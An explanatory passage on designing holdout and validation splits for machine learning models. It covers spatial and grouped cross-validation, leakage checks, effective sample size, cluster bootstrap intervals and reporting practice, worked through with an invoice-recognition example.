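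They simulated 100 landscapes that followed the same rules but had no spatial connection. To find the true error, they trained a random forest on each landscape and tested it on the other 99. They then estimated the error from each landscape alone, using several kinds of cross-validation. The table gives the average RMSE over all the settings they tried and the share of estimates that fell within the middle 90% of the true errors.

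| Method | Average RMSE | Estimates in the target range |
|---|---|---|
| True error on other landscapes | 0.715 | 90% |
| Hold out clusters of nearby points | 0.743 | 37% |
| Hold out square blocks | 0.664 | 28% |
| Random folds | 0.440 | 2% |
| Hold out single points with a buffer | 0.429 | 1% |

Random folds greatly underestimated the error. Holding out blocks or clusters came much closer, but even with the best settings, only about 60% of the estimates fell in the target range. These methods worked best when the test points were, on average, far enough from the training points that their outcomes were no longer correlated. Removing too much training data, for example by dividing the landscape into only two blocks, made the estimates too pessimistic.

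This simulation supports blocking for a model that will be used in a new region. It doesn't resolve the critics' objection, because the true error was measured on landscapes where the model had no training points. Mahoney and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to the accuracy of maps.

Watson, Reid and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction and Model Evaluation for Space-Time Data*, simulated estimating air pollution between monitoring stations that each take many readings over time, which is closer to the use the critics have in mind. They placed 50 or 150 monitors on a simulated map, trained three kinds of model and calculated the true error at the places without monitors.

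Buffered validation overstated the error in every scenario. Random folds of individual readings understated it, especially for flexible models, because the training set included readings from the same monitor on other days. The most accurate method left out all readings from one monitor at a time and kept neighbouring monitors in the training set.

Watson and colleagues explain that each method estimates the error of a different kind of prediction. Random folds of readings estimate the error for missing days at existing monitors, leaving out one monitor estimates it for places between monitors, and a small buffer estimates it for more distant places. Blocks or buffers large enough to remove all correlation estimate the error for entirely new conditions, much like the separate landscapes in the other simulation. The two simulations define the true error differently, so different methods perform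 best in them.

The choice of split also affected which model scored best on real data. Watson and colleagues used 25,236 ozone readings from 186 California monitors during the 2008 wildfire season. For the week of 28 July, random folds gave a mean squared error of 0.042 for a random forest and 0.070 for kriging, a statistical method that models how similarity declines with distance. When the researchers left out one monitor at a time, kriging had the lowest error of the three models. Nobody measured ozone between the monitors that week, so the true ranking there is unknown, but the simulations suggest that the test on left-out monitors is the better guide.

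## How should a holdout be chosen and built?

To choose a holdout, a developer works backwards from the cases the model will face. The procedure has six steps:

1. State the claim about future use that the score should support.
2. List what the new cases will share with the training data, such as suppliers, layouts, authors or dates.
3. Choose the unit to hold out from the things they won't share.
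4. Assign whole units to the training, validation and test sets before cutting them into passages or generating variants.
5. Check the finished sets for overlap.
6. Report a random split beside the holdout.

### From the claim to the unit

One dataset can need several holdouts. Karroucha, Oliver and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design*, give the example of a model that predicts how strongly a drug molecule binds to RNA. Early in a search, chemists know little about either, so both the RNAs and the drug molecules in the test set should differ from those in training. Later, when chemists refine compounds for an RNA they have already studied, only the drug molecules need to differ. When they look for a new use for an existing drug, only the RNAs need to differ.

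A holdout may be unnecessary if the model will only finish labelling the existing archive. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, says the same of text classifiers that will never classify texts by new people.

When data could be split by any of several units, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends the highest-level practical unit that keeps related examples together, such as the supplier instead of the invoice. This protects against leakage but can make the test harder than the intended use. In the study of code lines, holding out whole repositories gave the lowest score, although a team with its own history would never face a wholly unseen repository. If nine tenths of a company's future invoices will come from known suppliers, a supplier holdout represents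 only the remaining tenth.

### Assigning units and checking them

The invoice company should assign each invoice to a set before cutting it into five passages. A second scan or a reworded copy belongs with the original. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, follows this order. Its builders grouped near-identical images, added altered copies to the group of their source image, and only then assigned groups to the training and test sets. They measured overlap as

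leakage rate = (test images with a group mate in training) / (all test images).

The rate was 0.75 for a random split of images and 0 for the group split. The group split gives 0 by construction, even if the grouping is wrong. For instance, an altered copy could end up outside its source's group if that group had already reached its limit of 500 images. A useful check therefore compares the finished sets by some other measure, as Kocur did with the Polish documents. For invoices, the company could look for suppliers' tax numbers that appear in both sets under different layout labels.

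### Later invoices in unseen layouts

If the company wants to know how the model will handle next year's invoices from new suppliers, it needs to combine a time-based holdout with a template-based one. Suppose 1,500 of its 10,000 invoices date from 2024, spread evenly over the 50 layouts, and it holds out ten layouts.

| Date | 40 familiar layouts | 10 held-out layouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2023 | 6,800 invoices | 1,700 invoices |
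| 2024 | 1,200 invoices | 300 invoices |

The model trains only on invoices from the top left cell. The combined test set is the bottom right cell, with 300 invoices or 1,500 passages. A random fifth of the archive would have supplied 10,000 test passages, and holding out all of 2024 would have supplied 7,500. If one in ten invoices is in foreign currency, a separate score for those invoices would use only 150 passages. The training set shrinks too, because it must exclude the 1,700 older invoices in the held-out layouts. If labels take three months, it must also exclude the invoices from the end of 2023.

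The other cells are still useful for testing. Suppose the company keeps some invoices in the top left cell out of training, and the model scores 92% on those, 88% on later invoices in familiar layouts, 83% on earlier invoices in unseen layouts and 74% on the combined test set. The score drops by 4 points with the later date alone, 9 with the unfamiliar layout alone and 18 with both. A company that ran the two holdouts separately and added the losses would expect 79% on the combined set. The four sets contain different invoices, so part of each difference may arise because some sets are harder than others.

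To get more test cases, the company can run the procedure five times, holding out a different ten layouts each time. Each invoice from 2024 is then tested once, on a model trained only on earlier invoices in other layouts, which gives 1,500 test invoices in 50 layouts. This requires training five models, and the average score describes all five instead of the one the company will use. The results also still depend on a single cutoff date.

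Holding out two kinds of group at once is sometimes impossible without discarding data. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tests a system for moving databases from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL, using 1,833 pairs of items from the two systems. In the original split, 72% of the test pairs had a PostgreSQL item that also occurred in training. The researchers considered keeping together all pairs that shared either a PostgreSQL item or a family of documentation pages, but this linked 1,754 pairs into a single group, which couldn't be divided between training and test. They instead grouped pairs by PostgreSQL item alone, which gave 664 groups and removed the overlap in PostgreSQL items. Of the 113 documentation families in the new test set, 88 still occur in training, so the score doesn't show how the system would do on unfamiliar topics.

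### Why the number of groups limits precision

The formula used earlier for pages built from a few form templates also applies to passages from the same document. For N examples in groups of m, a correlation r between results in the same group multiplies the variance of the average score by 1 + (m − 1)r, which gives

effective size = N / [1 + (m − 1)r].

With 300 passages from 15 documents, m is 20. If r = 0.3, the effective size is 300 / 6.7, or about 45. For a model that gets 80% right, the 95% interval widens from about 4.5 points on either side to almost 12.

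Labelling more passages from the same 15 documents would hardly help, because the effective size stays below the number of groups divided by r, here 15 / 0.3 = 50. The same 300 passages taken from 60 documents would be worth 136 independent ones. In a similar comparison by Anglin, for 400 texts with a score of 0.90 and r = 0.1, the interval is ±4.3 points with ten texts per person and ±9.3 points with fifty.

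The correlation is between the model's results, so a developer has to estimate it from those results, not from how similar the texts look. It also depends on which quantity the developer reports. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) examined how precisely a sample determines a cutoff, such as the score that 95% of cases fall below. About 1,000 rows drawn as whole documents estimated a cutoff at the median as precisely as 217 independent rows would, and one at the 95th percentile as precisely as 621 would. A developer who reports both a detector's accuracy and a threshold for false alarms therefore needs a separate effective sample size for each.

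Groups of unequal size need another correction. Anglin accepts the average group size as a reasonable value for m, but Noonan shows that this understates the variance when r is positive. The better value is

m = (sum of the squared group sizes) / (sum of the group sizes).

Suppose one of the 15 documents supplies 160 of the 300 passages and the others supply ten each. The average is still 20 passages per document, but the formula gives 90, so the effective size drops from 45 to about 11.

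Benchmarks built from templates can contain far fewer independent questions than their size suggests. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions about machine maintenance from 118 rules written by experts. They estimate a correlation of 0.896 within rules and an effective size of about 130 questions. That size is probably too low, because their 95% intervals based on whole rules were 3.2 times as wide as those based on single questions, which corresponds to 5,180 / 3.2², or about 500 independent questions. Even at that size, the benchmark can't separate the leading models. A test on whole rules gave p = 0.51 for the difference between the top two, meaning that equally good models would differ at least this much about half the time. Treating every question as independent gave p = 0.15.

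### Resampling by group

Many scores, including F1, have no simple formula for their uncertainty. Developers can estimate it with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test set with replacement and recalculates the score each time. When examples come in groups, developers should draw whole groups rather than single examples. With 15 documents, each round draws 15 documents, some more than once and others not at all, and keeps all their passages. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form a 95% confidence interval. To compare two models, developers score both on each draw and record the difference.

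Anglin calls this the cluster bootstrap and tested it on simulated data, with about 30 texts per person and a true score of 0.90. Intervals that treated the texts as independent should have contained the true score 95% of the time but did so only about 65% of the time. The cluster bootstrap did much better, but with fewer than 20 people its intervals still contained the true score less than 90% of the time, so it would probably give too narrow an interval for the 15 documents.

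Two methods came close to 95%. The hierarchical bootstrap resamples people, then resamples texts within each person. Anglin also added an artificial person with one right and one wrong answer, which keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when scores are high. The other method multiplies the effective size by (z/t)², where z is 1.96 and t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. With 15 documents, t is 2.145, which reduces the effective size from 45 to about 37.

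For the combined invoice holdout, the units to resample are the ten layouts rather than the 300 invoices in the test set. Lonkar likewise advises resampling at the highest independent level, such as the supplier or template family.

Resampling the test set doesn't show how much the model itself would have changed if other groups had been held out. To include that uncertainty, a developer has to repeat the whole split and retrain the model each time. Rapolai, Makgai and Arashi (2026) did this in *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability*, using 2,039 molecules with 1,102 different scaffolds to predict which molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. The best random forest's AUC was 0.972 on a random split and averaged 0.959 over 200 scaffold splits. The 95% interval was 0.0265 wide under the scaffold splits, about 2.4 times the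 width of 0.011 under the random split.

Rapolai and colleagues attribute the scaffold splits' wider interval to the smaller number of independent groups, but they calculated the two intervals differently. For the random split, they resampled the training molecules 1,000 times and kept the same test set, while each scaffold split changed both sets. Some of the extra width therefore comes from changing the test molecules. Using 200 random splits would have been a fairer comparison.

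### Choosing the validation set

The test set should imitate future use, but building the validation set the same way can produce a worse model. With a cutoff of 1 January 2024, the company would train on 2018–2022, choose settings on 2023 and test on 2024. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) compared validating on the latest data, as in this example, with validating on examples chosen at random from all the data before the cutoff. Across 11 kinds of model on the *TabReD* benchmark, with the later test period unchanged, random selection improved test scores by 2.17% on average.

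Using the latest examples before the test period for validation may lower test scores for two reasons. The first is training lag, which means the model never learns from the examples that most resemble the test period. In an experiment with three models, removing the lag improved scores by 1.62%. The second is validation bias. The validation period directly follows the training period, while the test period is further away, so validation favours settings that suit a smaller change in the data than the model will face in testing. Reducing this mismatch improved scores by 0.59%.

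Their alternative is to train on the latest data and validate on the oldest. The company would train on 2019–2023 and validate on 2018, which is as far before the training period as 2024 is after it. If late labels force a gap between training and test, the same gap is needed between validation and training. The average improvement was 2.18%, the same as with random validation, but the standard deviation of the scores increased by 17% on average, compared with 154% for random validation. The method assumes that data change at a roughly steady pace, so that data from a year before the training period differ from it about as much as data from a year after. A new accounting rule in 2024 would break that assumption.

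*Beyond IID* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. On the grouped and time-based datasets in its benchmark, validation sets that matched the task did better on average than random ones. However, its time-based validation differs from what Cai and Ye criticise. The researchers split the training period into intervals, usually eight, validated on each in turn and averaged the predictions of the resulting models. With eight intervals, seven of the models trained on the latest one, which removes most of the training lag.

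The evidence from *Beyond IID* is also limited. It compares three kinds of model on one test split per dataset, and its summary combines grouped with time-based data. The ranking of the three models stayed the same, but this is weak evidence because only six rankings are possible. *Beyond IID* treats the best validation method for such data as an open question.

The case for building the validation set the same way as the test set is stronger for document-based or template-based holdouts than for time-based ones. A random validation set shares documents or layouts with the training set, so it favours settings that help the model recognise them. Splitting by document or template avoids this without making the training data older. For a time-based holdout, the developer should avoid taking the latest data out of training to use for validation.

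### Software for group and similarity splits

If the data already contain a column of identifiers, standard tools are enough. scikit-learn supports group splits and time-ordered splits, and *bioLeak* (2026), an R package, builds splits by subject, batch, study or time. The user has to name the column, so the software can't correct a poor choice of unit.

Other tools infer groups from similarity. *ReLaG* (2026) links similar examples into groups and keeps each group in one set. It can use unlabelled data from the intended application to decide how similar two examples must be to count as related, and it returns a random split if it finds no structure. It also reports an effective size for the dataset. The researchers tested it on molecules and proteins. It needs a meaningful measure of distance, which may be hard to define for other kinds of data. According to *Refnd*, CD-HIT, another common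 program for grouping biological sequences, has the same weakness as MMseqs2.

*Splytters* (2026), a Python library, offers 31 ways of splitting data. Some make the test set as different as possible from the training set. Others do the opposite, for example by ensuring that each test example's nearest neighbour is in the training set. The score on this second kind of split is an optimistic upper limit. If the model scores almost as high on an ordinary random split, near-copies may be helping it there too.

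### What to report

For financial documents, Lonkar recommends publishing at least three test sets: new documents in known templates, documents from unseen templates or institutions, and documents from a later period or different scanning conditions. Scores for known and unseen templates should be reported separately. If a developer adapts the model with samples from a test institution, that institution no longer counts as held out. Lonkar presents no experiments, so the evidence for these recommendations comes from other work, such as the results for registration forms and receipts.

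A report on the invoice model would need to state:

- the claim about future use, the unit held out and the cutoff date;
- the number of passages, invoices, suppliers and layouts in each set;
- how the developer looked for overlap, and how much remained;
- how the developer chose the validation set;
- separate scores for known and unseen layouts, and for earlier and later invoices;
- an interval for each score, with the unit used for resampling;
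- the score on a random split with the same amount of training data.

The random-split score lets readers compare results with older work and see how much the model gains from familiar units. Readers can weight the separate scores by their own mix of layouts, but Lonkar advises against inventing a mix when nobody knows it.

The number of groups matters even when the model makes no mistakes. With no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, which is 1% for 300 passages. If those passages provide only as much information as 45 independent ones, the limit is nearly 7%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which discusses safety tests built from a few prompt templates, cautions that using an effective size in such a formula gives only an approximation. A test without errors also provides no variation from which to estimate the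 correlation r, so the developer has to take r from another test or state an assumed value.
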